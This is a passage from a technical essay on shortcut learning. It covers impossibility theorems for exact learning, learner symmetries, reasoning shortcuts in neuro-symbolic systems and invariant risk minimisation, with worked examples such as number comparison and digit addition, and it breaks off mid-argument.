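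The result depends on how the training inputs are sampled. If a developer arranges for half of them to be ties, then $p$ is 1/2, and only about one in a thousand samples of ten examples contains no ties. The theorem is still true for this distribution, but it no longer rules out anything of interest. Because the theorem assumes a fixed distribution, it shows that the comparison problem is hard to learn from uniformly random inputs, not that it is hard to learn in general.

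To choose that example, though, someone has to know that the two rules disagree on ties. This is easy to see when both rules can be written down, but it is much harder to know which inputs a trained network will get wrong. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis found this with transformers they trained to check addition. With ten-bit numbers, ten of the 150 models passed every earlier check but failed on held-out sums, typically only a handful each. No two of the ten failed on the same input, but ten well-chosen examples are enough to expose them all. Random sampling needs 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the held-out set, to do so with 95% probability.

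Their experiment is about checking finished models and the theorem is about learning, but the cause is the same. The experiment also makes the theorem more relevant to practice, because it shows that ordinary training sometimes produces rules that differ from the target on a handful of inputs.

### Two possible targets, not one

A learner that ignores its data and always returns $h_{\geq}$ succeeds when the target is $h_{\geq}$ and fails when it is $h_{>}$. This is consistent with the theorem, which only guarantees that a learner fails on at least one of the two targets.

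It is therefore a result about pairs of possible targets. In the ordinary statistical setting, there is a similar jump in the number of examples needed when going from one possible target to two. According to a footnote in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), a learner needs no examples if there is only one possible target. If there are two, reaching an expected loss of $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ takes on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)\ln(1/\delta)$ examples in the worst case, unless the two are exact opposites. One example is then enough, because they disagree on every input.

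György and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the theorem, which doesn't give the number of examples a particular learner needs for a particular task. They call this the more practical question, since in the end only one learner has to succeed at reasoning in natural language. To get a bound for a single target, they have to assume that the learner has certain symmetries.

A learner that always returns $h_{\geq}$ succeeds when $h_{\geq}$ is the target only because the answer is built in, so its success does not show that other learners are at fault. If a fair coin decides which rule is the target, averaging the two failure probabilities in the proof shows that every learner, including this one, fails with probability at least $(1-p)^n/2$. This bound is very nearly 1/2 for 100 bits and any practical sample size.

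Prior knowledge helps when it is accurate. If a developer knows that nine out of ten such programs should count ties as 1, a learner that assumes so will fail only about one time in ten. This improvement comes from the developer's knowledge, not from the examples.

Under this theorem, a learner has an excuse only for errors on inputs where rules that fit the data disagree. If these two rules are the only candidates, a learner that mislabels 7 and 2 is at fault, because both rules give that input the same label.

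### Whether this failure is a shortcut

A program that has learned $h_{>}$ when the target is $h_{\geq}$ has learned a shortcut under György and colleagues' strict definition. Like the image classifiers that rely on grass, it passes every practical test drawn from the training distribution but fails completely on a recognisable kind of input.

In other respects it is nothing like them. The program uses every bit of both numbers and gives each bit the correct weight. The data contain no shortcut feature, because the target rule depends on the same properties of the input. The wrong rule also takes exactly as much work to compute as the right one. If the target had been $h_{>}$, the same program would have been correct and $h_{\geq}$ would have been the shortcut. It seems odd to call a rule a shortcut when it is just as direct as the alternative and differs from it only in a convention about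 ties.

*Underdetermination* would be a clearer name for this, because the sample fits more than one rule and the learner returned the wrong one. Some shortcuts in the everyday sense arise this way, and the theorem covers those too. When every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, classifying by animal and classifying by background always give the same label, so $p$ is 0. If 1 photograph in 10,000 breaks the pattern, a sample of 1,000 will contain no exception about 90% of the time, and the learner is still mostly guessing.

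But if 1 photograph in 100 breaks the pattern, the theorem applies only to samples of fewer than 50. If a learner still relies on the background after training on 1,000 photographs, there must be another explanation, such as a lenient objective or a preference built into its training method. As a rule of thumb, underdetermination can explain a shortcut only when exceptions are so rare that the sample probably contains few or none.

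Under the strict definition, the comparison example supports the claim by György and colleagues that some shortcuts are unavoidable. But it contains no surface cue that a learner could use in place of the property that matters, so it does not show that any learner must rely on such a cue. Readers who think of cows and grass when they see the word "shortcut" may assume the result is broader than it is.

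### Reasons to demand correctness on every input

An expected loss of $9 \times 10^{-16}$ would satisfy most people, so the theorem matters only to someone with a reason to want a stronger guarantee. György and colleagues give several, all about systems that are supposed to reason.

One is that the developer of a general-purpose system does not know what inputs it will receive. Expected loss depends on the input distribution, and the training distribution may not resemble the one in use. Suppose a shop uses the comparison program to check whether a customer has paid enough, with the amount paid as LEFT and the amount owed as RIGHT. Almost all customers pay exactly what they owe, so almost every input is a tie. A program that learned $h_{>}$ from random pairs of numbers would have scored perfectly in testing, but it would turn away almost every customer. Since the developer cannot list every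 use in advance, they argue, the system should work for all input distributions, which means working on every input.

This argument is persuasive for comparing numbers, where ties are rare in training only because the inputs were random. Anyone can produce a tie by entering the same number twice. The argument also suggests an easier remedy when the program's use is known, which is to collect the training examples from that use. A shop that trained its program on real payments would have seen a tie almost immediately.

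They also argue that flawless deduction is possible, because formal systems already achieve it, and that aiming for it spares designers from deciding which failures are acceptable. They add that as societies let AI systems act more independently, even an unlikely mistake becomes intolerable if it could be catastrophic. This last reason is stronger for a system that controls something dangerous than for one that compiles shopping lists, which is also among the uses they mention.

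Developers currently improve language models by testing them on a growing collection of benchmarks, adding training data where they do badly, and training them again. György and colleagues observe that newer models often avoid the reported failures, but people keep finding new ones of the same sort, so it is unclear whether the improvements are fundamental. They see this cycle as a sign that developers already want models to be correct on every input but are using methods designed for good average performance.

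They consider the reply that this approach is working and might eventually find a set of examples that teaches the exact rule, or at least produce systems that seem logically coherent for all practical purposes. They don't claim to refute this, and they concede that, strictly speaking, a useful system may not need to handle every novel situation. They answer that safety would still require exactness, and that stating the goal openly would speed up progress even if developers kept their present methods.

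## Learners without built-in preferences need more data

The theorem about pairs of rules covers a learner that must handle either of two targets, but a developer usually has only one target. György and colleagues get a bound for a single target by assuming the learner is impartial in certain ways. A learner that favours neither $h_{\geq}$ nor $h_{>}$ cannot do well on one by doing badly on the other.

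### Symmetric learners

Suppose two people train the same kind of network on the same examples, except that one of them has changed every label 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. If the learner has no preference for either label, the second network should give the opposite answer to the first on every input. A learner that behaves this way has *label symmetry*. More generally, let $g$ be a way of transforming data and rules, and let $A(D)$ be the rule that the learner returns when given the data $D$. The learner is symmetric under $g$ if

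$$A(gD) = gA(D)$$

Transforming the data before training has the same effect as transforming the learned rule afterwards. If the learner makes random choices, the two resulting rules only need to have the same probability distribution.

György and colleagues discuss three such symmetries. The table shows which hold for transformers and for multilayer networks, in which every unit of the first layer receives every input. Both start from random weights.

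| Symmetry | Change to the data | Multilayer network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The labels 0 and 1 trade places | Yes, if each set of last-layer starting weights is as likely as its negative | Yes, when there are two labels |
| Variable | The components of every input move to new positions, in the same way each time | Yes | No |
| Token | The symbols that make up the inputs trade names | Depends on which numbers stand for the symbols | Yes |

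Variable symmetry holds for multilayer networks because each first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, which stays the same if the inputs and weights are reordered in the same way. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that if the weights are reordered to match the inputs before training, they still match after every training step. The starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution, so every ordering of them is equally likely, and the order of the inputs doesn't affect the probability of any outcome. Transformers lack this symmetry because they normally receive information about each token's position.

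These are symmetries of the training procedure, not of the rule it produces. A multilayer network can learn a rule that depends only on the first bit. Variable symmetry just means that if the first and fifth bits had been swapped in the data, the network would have learned the same rule about the fifth bit. In *On the non-universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) warn against confusing the two.

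### From two targets to one

Let $\varphi(h)$ be the probability that a symmetric learner fails to return the target $h$ from $n$ examples, and let $gh$ be the target transformed by $g$. Suppose $g$ leaves the input distribution unchanged, as reordering bits does when all bit strings are equally likely.

A random sample labelled by $gh$ then has the same distribution as a transformed sample labelled by $h$. Because the learner is symmetric, it is exactly as likely to return $gh$ from the first as to return $h$ from an untransformed sample. It must therefore fail equally often on both targets:

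$$\varphi(gh) = \varphi(h)$$

For any two different rules, the two failure probabilities add up to at least $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the probability that the rules disagree on a random input. If the two rules are $h$ and $gh$, both failure probabilities are $\varphi(h)$, so

$$\varphi(h) \geq \frac{(1-p_g)^n}{2}, \qquad p_g = \Pr(h(X) \neq gh(X))$$

As before, the learner fails with probability above 1/4 if $n$ is below $1/(2p_g)$. The strongest bound comes from whichever transformation changes the target least, provided that it does change it:

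$$n < \frac{1}{2\,\min_{g\,:\,gh \neq h}\, p_g}$$

This is Theorem 3.3 of György and colleagues, with one correction. The minimum has to leave out every transformation that does not change the target, because the proof needs two different rules. The printed statement leaves out only the transformation that does nothing, but reordering the bits also leaves the rule "answer 1 if at least three bits are 1" unchanged. For that rule, the printed formula gives $p_g = 0$ and an infinite bound, which would mean that no learner with variable symmetry could ever learn it reliably. But a learner that memorises the label of every input in its sample and tosses a coin for the rest has all three symmetries, and it learns any rule exactly once the sample contains every input.

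If a learner has more symmetries, the minimum is taken over more transformations, so the bound can only rise or stay the same. The assumption about inputs, by contrast, limits where the theorem applies. If the numbers to be compared were real payments, their leading bits would mostly be 0, and reordering the bits would produce a very different set of inputs. Symmetry would then show only that the learner fails equally often on the original problem and on a different problem with different inputs, which doesn't help bound either failure rate.

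### Comparing numbers with a symmetric learner

Swapping the two halves of the input and flipping the labels turns $h_{\geq}$ into $h_{>}$:

| Inputs | Label from $h_{\geq}$ | After swapping the halves | After also flipping the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT is larger | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RIGHT is larger | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The numbers are equal | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is $h_{>}$, which differs from $h_{\geq}$ only on ties. Ties are a fraction $2^{-d/2}$ of inputs, so a multilayer network with both symmetries needs at least $2^{d/2}/2$ uniformly random examples to learn $h_{\geq}$ with a failure rate of 1/4 or less. For two 50-bit numbers, that is $2^{49}$ examples. This bound applies to $h_{\geq}$ specifically, whereas the previous one applied only to one of two targets.

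Variable symmetry alone gives an even higher bound. Suppose we swap the last two bits of LEFT, so that 5 (101) becomes 6 (110) and vice versa. With three-bit numbers, this changes the label from $h_{\geq}$ on only four of the 64 inputs: when LEFT is 1 or 2 and RIGHT is 2, and when LEFT is 5 or 6 and RIGHT is 6. In general, the swap affects half as many inputs as there are ties, which doubles the bound to $2^{d/2}$, the figure that György and colleagues give for multilayer networks. Unlike a person, a multilayer network has to learn the order of the digits in a number from examples, including the order of the last two bits.

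György and colleagues remark that a similar result holds for transformers, but they do not work it out. Transformers lack variable symmetry, so swapping the halves does not work, but exchanging the tokens 0 and 1 does. With three-bit numbers, this exchange turns each number $k$ into $7-k$, so 5 and 3 become 2 and 4, and the larger number is now on the other side. Equal numbers stay equal. Flipping the labels as well produces $h_{>}$, as in the table, and the bound is again $2^{d/2}/2$. If the transformer writes its answer using the same two tokens, exchanging them everywhere also flips the labels.

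This argument works only if the transformer has both symmetries. Exchanging only the tokens gives a rule that disagrees with $h_{\geq}$ on every input except ties, so a single example would nearly always distinguish the two rules.

The same kind of argument works with more than two labels. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) applies it to modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. If some remainders never appear as answers in the sample, a learner that treats all labels alike cannot tell those remainders apart.

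### Older results on the price of impartiality

György and colleagues trace the idea to Tom Mitchell's 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Mitchell considered a learner that treats every possible rule as a candidate and has no preference among those that fit the data. Such a learner can't classify any new input, because exactly half of the rules that fit the data label that input 1. In the three-bit comparison problem, twenty different labelled inputs would leave about 18 trillion rules that fit, and these would split evenly on each of the other 44 inputs.

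Practical learners are less impartial than that, but their symmetries can still make them need many examples, even when the objective is only a low expected loss. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) studied learners whose predictions stay the same when all the inputs, in both training and testing, are rotated as points in space. He considered problems in which the label is 1 if one particular feature reaches some threshold. For any rotationally invariant learner, there is a problem of this kind that requires a number of examples at least proportional to the number of features divided by $\varepsilon$ to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$. A good method for selecting features needs only a number proportional to the logarithm of the number of features. Rotation turns one feature into a mixture of many, so a rotationally invariant learner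 that can find the one relevant feature must be equally good at finding any such mixture.

Ng also compared two versions of logistic regression that differed only in their penalty. The simulated data had one relevant feature, up to 1,000 features in total, and 100 training examples. One version penalises the sum of the squared weights, which makes it rotationally invariant. Its error rate rapidly approached 50% as he added irrelevant features. The other penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours rules that use few features, and its error rate stayed very low.

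Li, Zhang and Arora found a larger gap between multilayer and convolutional neural networks. In their example, the input is $d$ random numbers, and the label depends on whether the first half or the second half has the larger sum of squares. They proved that multilayer networks with standard gradient training and normally distributed starting weights need a number of examples that grows at least as fast as $d^2$, whereas a convolutional network needs only a fixed number, however large $d$ is. A wide enough multilayer network can compute anything the convolutional network can, so the difference must come from what training favours. The optimiser also matters, because the popular method Adam preserves variable symmetry but not rotational symmetry.

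Abbe and Boix-Adserà showed that symmetry can also increase computing time. In one of their problems, each of the $d$ inputs is $+1$ or $-1$, and the target is the remainder when their sum is divided by 8. A multilayer network with symmetric random starting weights treats an input and its negative alike, so if it could learn this target, it could also learn the version in which an unknown subset of the inputs has the opposite sign. Learning that version would solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. If they are right, stochastic gradient descent cannot learn the target accurately from noisy labels in time polynomial in $d$.

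### Whether a missing preference is the learner's fault

Ng lists the perceptron, ordinary logistic regression and support vector machines with most kernels among the rotationally invariant learners. Naive Bayes and the version of logistic regression that favours few features are among those he lists as lacking that symmetry, but they still treat their features alike regardless of order. The bound of $2^{d/2}$ for comparing numbers therefore applies to all of these methods, and replacing a neural network with any of them would not avoid it.

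The failure nevertheless depends on the learner as well as the task, because building in a preference can remove it, though the learner then fails more often on the other rule. Suppose that $h_{\geq}$ and $h_{>}$ are the only candidates, the numbers have ten bits, and the sample has 1,000 random examples. The sample contains no ties about 38% of the time, so a learner's failure probabilities on the two rules must add up to at least 38%. A learner with no preference between the rules fails at least 19% of the time on each. A learner that labels ties 1 unless the data contradict it never fails on $h_{\geq}$ but fails 38% of the time on $h_{>}$.

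A developer who has no reason to expect $h_{\geq}$ has no grounds to blame the impartial learner for its mistakes on ties. In Ng's example, however, a developer may well know that few features matter without knowing which ones. Logistic regression with the wrong penalty doesn't use that knowledge, so it is fair to blame the learner, or at least whoever chose it.

The targets that a built-in preference makes harder to learn may also never come up in practice. A convolutional network loses some of its advantage on pictures with scrambled pixels, but people rarely need to classify those. György and colleagues think generality is harder to give up when reasoning with natural language, because people can phrase the same problem in so many ways. They expect a learner for this purpose to need many symmetries, and so to be slow to learn exactly.

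One suggested remedy is to force the learned rule to be symmetric, which removes some of the learner's freedom. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) describes a transformer of this kind. It processes each interchangeable symbol in its own parallel stream and combines the streams without regard to their order. Renaming those symbols in the input therefore renames them in the output and changes nothing else. This preference suits formulas whose variable names are arbitrary, but it is a bad one to build in wherever the names carry information.

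Symmetry in the learner also does no harm when the target has the same symmetry. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) studies simplified transformers on sequence tasks in which only the pattern of repeated tokens matters. If the starting weights are symmetric, an idealised form of gradient descent keeps these models unaffected by how the tokens are named. In one two-layer setup, the models can then compare two tokens only by checking whether they are the same. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) notes that a model that relies on relations between tokens in this way can also handle tokens that were absent from training. The same symmetry makes number comparison harder, because swapping 0 and 1 reverses the order of the numbers.

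### What pretraining does to the symmetry

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large body of text before training it for a particular task. Abbe and Boix-Adserà note that the symmetries of a deep learning algorithm depend on its starting weights as well as its optimiser and architecture. Pretraining replaces the random starting weights with ones that reflect how people use each token. People do not use 0 and 1 interchangeably, so a pretrained model need not treat them alike, and Theorem 3.3 does not cover its later training on number comparison.

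One could instead treat pretraining and later training as a single run from random weights. The learner would then be symmetric again, but the theorem still would not apply because the data are not symmetric. Text with every 0 and 1 swapped would be full of impossible dates and wrong sums, so it is far less likely than ordinary text.

The bound for pairs of targets still holds, because it doesn't assume symmetry. A pretrained model that receives only labelled pairs of unequal numbers still has to guess how to label ties, though pretraining may have given it a preference. A description of the task can remove the need to guess. If the developer asks whether LEFT is "at least" RIGHT, a model that has learned from text what "at least" means has information about the target that the labelled pairs did not contain.

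Pretraining can therefore supply a preference that nobody designed. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspected that this was why their pretrained network ignored the copyright tag on horse pictures. It is hard to say in general how much symmetry remains after pretraining, or how much more data a partly symmetric learner needs. Abbe and Boix-Adserà leave open even the simpler case in which the learner is fully symmetric and the data are only approximately so.

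## When the best-scoring model is itself a shortcut

In the comparison problem, more data would eventually help, because a large enough random sample contains a tie. Other shortcuts persist no matter how much data the learner gets from the same distribution. In those cases, a shortcut has the lowest expected loss on the training distribution, either alone or jointly with another rule, so a learner can minimise that loss perfectly and still return a shortcut.

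### Noisy core features

Suppose a label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a learner has two features for predicting it. For either label, the core feature is correct 80% of the time and the shortcut feature 90% of the time, and their errors are independent given the label.

Let $Y$ be the label, and let $c$ and $s$ be the labels that the core feature and the shortcut feature point to. Because the errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the odds as a product:

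$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid c,s)}{P(Y=0 \mid c,s)} = \frac{P(c \mid Y=1)}{P(c \mid Y=0)} \cdot \frac{P(s \mid Y=1)}{P(s \mid Y=0)}$$

A core feature that points to 1 multiplies the odds of label 1 by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and one that points to 0 divides them by 4. The shortcut feature multiplies or divides them by 9. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\text{log-odds} = \pm \ln 4 \pm \ln 9 \approx \pm 1.39 \pm 2.20$$

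Each sign is plus if the cue points to 1 and minus if it points to 0. The most accurate rule answers 1 when the total is positive. The second term, which comes from the shortcut, is larger and always sets the sign of the total, so the rule always gives the shortcut's answer. The core feature affects only how confident the rule should be. The rule is right 97% of the time when the cues agree and 69% of the time when they don't.

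| Which cues are right | Share of training examples | Share where the shortcut is right only 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 8% |
| Only the shortcut feature | 18% | 2% |
| Only the core feature | 8% | 72% |
| Neither | 2% | 18% |

A rule that follows the shortcut is right in the first two rows, so it scores 90% in training and 10% in the new setting. A rule that follows the core feature alone scores 80% in both. A larger sample would only give more precise estimates of the percentages in the middle column.

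But better information about the core feature could help. If the learner had two core cues with independent errors, each right 80% of the time, they would outweigh the shortcut whenever they agreed, since their combined log-odds (1.39 + 1.39) exceed the shortcut's 2.20. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also lists noise as one reason for shortcuts, since models tend to learn them when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

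The conclusion changes if the core feature determines the label. Replacing 0.8 with 1 makes the core feature's term infinite, so the best rule follows that feature and gains nothing from the shortcut, even one that is right 99.9% of the time. If a learner still relies on the shortcut, as in the problem Puli and colleagues studied, the explanation can't be that the shortcut improves the best possible score.

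The source of the noise also matters. If fog hides some of the animals, nobody could do better than 80% by looking at the animal. But if annotators mislabelled a fifth of the photographs at random, a rule that goes by the animal could be right every time and still score 80%, because the score measures agreement with the recorded labels. A rule that uses the background could beat that score only by predicting the annotators' mistakes, perhaps because the background had influenced them too.

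Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, trained networks on coloured pictures of handwritten digits that fit this analysis. The digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time and its colour 85% on average. The log-odds are 1.10 for shape and 1.73 for colour, so the best rule should go by colour. That rule would score 85% in training and 10% on test pictures, where colour matched the label only 10% of the time. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 86.4% in training and 14.5% on the test pictures, while one given only the shape scored 75.2% and 72.1%. The first network was therefore close to the best possible rule for its training distribution, and its failure on the test pictures is not a sign of bad training.

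### Labels that fit several meanings

A shortcut can also tie with the intended solution for the best score. This happens in *neuro-symbolic* systems, which combine a neural network with fixed logical rules. The network turns an input into concepts, such as the digits in two pictures, and the rules turn the concepts into a label, such as the sum of the digits. The training data usually include the label for each input but not the concepts.

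If $\beta$ is the rule that turns concepts $c$ into a label, the system gives the label $y$ for an input $x$ the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,\beta(c)=y} p(c \mid x)$$

Training raises the probability of the correct label. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the concept combinations that produce the label, regardless of which ones the network favours. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as an assignment of concepts that achieves the highest possible likelihood on the training data but does not match the true concepts.

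They give an example in which the training data contain only three sums: 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. If the same network reads every picture, two sets of readings get all three sums right:

| Digit in the picture | Intended reading | Shortcut reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only two readings of the digits fit all three sums, because the first sum allows the digit 0 to be read only as 0 or 1, and that choice fixes the other three digits. A million more pictures of the same three pairs would not break the tie, but a picture of 0 and 3 would, because the shortcut gives their sum as 5 instead of 3.

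The damage may appear only when someone uses the concepts for another purpose. Marconato and colleagues imagine a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still always stops when it should. But if an ambulance uses the same network with an added rule allowing it to ignore red lights in an emergency, it will not stop for pedestrians either.

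### Counting the optimal solutions

Marconato and colleagues derived a formula for the number of such solutions. Let $\alpha$ be a map from the true concepts to the ones the network reports. Under their assumptions (chiefly that each input has definite true concepts, which determine its label), $\alpha$ is optimal if it preserves the label of every combination $g$ in the training distribution:

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$$

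The number of maps that satisfy this condition equals the number of optimal solutions that assign concepts with certainty. One of these solutions is the intended one, and the rest are reasoning shortcuts.

A task can have a very large number of optimal maps even when the data include every combination of concepts. Suppose the concepts are three bits and the label indicates whether the number of 1s is odd. Each label applies to four of the eight combinations. A network that processes all three bits together can map each combination to any of the four with the same label, so there are $4^8$, or 65,536, optimal maps.

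All 65,536 produce the right label on every input, so their worst-case loss on the label is zero. None is a shortcut under György and colleagues' strict definition unless the target rule includes the concepts. Even learning the labels exactly does not guarantee that the concepts mean what the developer intended.

Marconato and colleagues tested whether training produces these shortcuts in three neuro-symbolic systems: DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. They trained each system repeatedly until they had 30 models with near-optimal likelihood. On the three-bit problem, every model had learned a reasoning shortcut. When the task was adding two handwritten digits, between 82.9% and 100% of the models had learned one, depending on the system. The training data included every possible combination in both problems.

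None of the models learned a shortcut when the researchers made them process each bit or digit separately. For addition, the reason is that the same network reads both pictures. Its readings of two pictures of the digit $d$ must add up to $2d$, so it must read $d$ correctly. This remedy relies on the developer knowing that a digit means the same thing in either position.

It stops working if the data omit too many combinations. In another experiment, the training data had only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, made from these sums:

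- 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8
- 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9

Suppose the network reads 0 as $t$. The sums then force it to read 6 as $6-t$, 4 as $4+t$, 8 as $8-t$ and 2 as $2+t$. These are all digits when $t$ is between 0 and 5, so there are six ways to read the even digits. There are also six ways to read the odd ones, which makes 36 in total. (Marconato and colleagues give 49, but the sums they list allow only 36.)

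One of the 36 reads each digit from 0 to 4 as five higher and each digit from 5 to 9 as five lower. It misreads every digit but still gets every training sum right. For 0 + 1, which is not a training sum, it would output 11 because it reads the digits as 5 and 6.

### Remedies for reasoning shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues tried three remedies on these 16 pairs: training the system to reconstruct the pictures from its concepts, adding an entropy penalty that encourages the network to use all ten digits equally often, and supplying the correct reading for pictures of 4 and 9. The table shows how well each system identified the digits, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect classifier.

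| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Even a perfect reconstruction penalty would not remove every shortcut. It prevents the network from giving two different digits the same reading, but the solution that exchanges even and odd digits keeps all ten distinct. The entropy penalty does not rule out this solution either, which also uses every digit.

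Adding the labels for 4 and 9 to the objective should have been enough, because it makes the intended solution the only optimal one. Reading 4 as 4 makes $t$ equal to 0, which determines the other even digits, and reading 9 as 9 determines the odd ones. Yet the labels alone did little for any of the systems. These remaining failures are therefore a fault in the training, which did not find the optimal solution.

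Adding a second task was more effective. In the example with three sums, the researchers also asked for the product of each pair. The shortcut gives 0 for the product of 1 and 3, so it is no longer optimal. Products alone would not be enough, because every 2 in these data appears with a 0, so the system could read the 2 as any digit without changing the product. Digit scores for all three systems rose from about 0 with sums alone to between 98.3 and 99.8 with both tasks. But with sums alone, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks scored only about 68 on the sums themselves, so they had not reached an optimum, and the tie between the shortcut and the correct solution can explain only part of their failure.

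On photographs of real driving scenes, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for choosing actions such as stopping or turning, and 39.4 for the 21 concepts behind them. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. A developer who chose between these two models by their action scores would pick the one that scored worse on concepts. However, some of the concept annotations were poor, which may account for part of the drop in the action score.

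Later work has tried to get more from a few labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) gives the system one labelled picture of each digit. For each training pair, the system considers digit combinations with the right sum and gives more weight to those whose digits resemble the labelled pictures. It identified 96% of digits correctly on a version of the even-and-odd problem, while an earlier method without labelled pictures identified 27%. On small Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, the figures were 99% and 32%. The two systems differ in both their method and the information they were given. Another earlier method that also used labelled pictures achieved similar digit accuracy, so the labels probably account for much of the gain.

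The number of labels needed to rule out shortcuts depends on how the rules combine. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with four kinds of picture, which stand for the digits 0 to 3. The rules require the first and fourth to add up to 3, and the second and third to add up to 3. Eight one-to-one assignments of digits to pictures satisfy these rules. Labelling the first picture as 0 leaves two assignments, and also labelling the second as 1 leaves only the intended one.

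Checking this for a large set of rules can be much harder. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether the rules allow only the intended assignment is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest set of extra labels that removes all the shortcuts is NP-hard. Their program can still check small problems by searching for every assignment that fits.

Extra knowledge helps only if it addresses the ambiguity that the labels leave. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses general knowledge about how concepts relate to one another. In its experiments, the method produced gains only where that knowledge resolved such an ambiguity.

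If no such information is available, a system can at least report that several readings fit. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that the system should spread its probability evenly over these readings, and cites methods from 2024 and 2025 designed to do so. Many systems cannot do this because they predict each concept independently. In the example with three sums, a picture of 0 and a picture of 1 could be read as (0, 1) or (1, 0). A system that gives each of these pairs probability 1/2 always gets a sum of 1, but one that chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability for each picture separately gets a sum of 1 only half the time. Training therefore pushes a system that predicts concepts independently to commit to one reading, although nothing in the data favours it.

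### Data from several environments

With the coloured digits, the shortcut had the best score outright, so the extra information must give a reason to prefer a lower-scoring rule. One approach is to collect data in several environments, such as different hospitals or years, and record which one each example came from. The learner can then look for a feature whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Lin and colleagues call such features invariant and take them to be the direct causes of the label.

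Half the training examples came from each of two environments. Shape matched the label 75% of the time in both, while colour matched it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Anyone who knows which environment each example came from can see that colour is the unstable feature.

Without that knowledge, it is impossible to tell. Lin and colleagues describe another process, in which colour is the core feature and matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When the environments are mixed together, both processes give exactly the same distribution:

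| Which features match the label | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| Only colour | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Only shape | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 3.75% |

They prove more generally that, for any such mixture of data, another process produces the same distribution but has different invariant features. Unlike in the comparison problem, even complete knowledge of the distribution of inputs and labels would not be enough to identify the invariant features.

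The result assumes that the learner has only inputs and labels and assumes nothing about how they arose. A learner with a built-in preference can therefore succeed if the preference suits the problem. Lin and colleagues tested this by training several methods on data from both processes. In each test, the shortcut feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy when shape is the core feature | Test accuracy when colour is the core feature |
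|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference trains an ordinary model and uses it to divide the data into groups, which then serve as environments. The method assumes that this first model relies on the shortcut. That was true when shape was the core feature, because colour had the better score. When colour was the core feature, it again had the better score, so the method discarded it and relied on shape.

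None of the methods without environment labels did well on both problems, so it would be unfair to blame ordinary training for its 14.5% result on the first. Another learner could do better on the first problem only by having a preference that would hurt it on the second.

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which a single classifier is the best possible in every environment at once. In Lin and colleagues' version, the learner minimises

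$$R + \lambda \sum_k \left( R_k - R_k^{\text{best}} \right)$$

Here $R$ is the average loss of the shared classifier, $R_k$ is the part of that loss from environment $k$, and $R_k^{\text{best}}$ is the same part for a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone. If the classifier uses only shape, fitting it separately to each environment does not lower the loss, so the penalty is zero. If it uses colour, separate fitting lowers the loss because colour is a more reliable predictor in one environment than in the other.

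With exact probabilities in this example, a classifier that uses both features has a penalty of only 0.0085, and its average log loss is 0.208 lower than that of a classifier that uses shape alone. So $\lambda$ has to be above about 24 before the learner chooses the shape-only classifier. It must then accept a substantially worse fit to its training data because of a slight difference between environments, which in a small sample could easily be chance.

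### Choosing what to record about each example

Developers often don't know how to divide their data into environments, but they may have recorded something else about each example, such as its time or location. Lin and colleagues propose learning the groups from this extra information, $Z$. Let $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ be the lowest expected log loss attainable from the listed information, let $X_v$ be the core features, and let $\rho(Z)$ be a way of grouping the examples by $Z$. Under some further assumptions, their method identifies the core features if two conditions hold:

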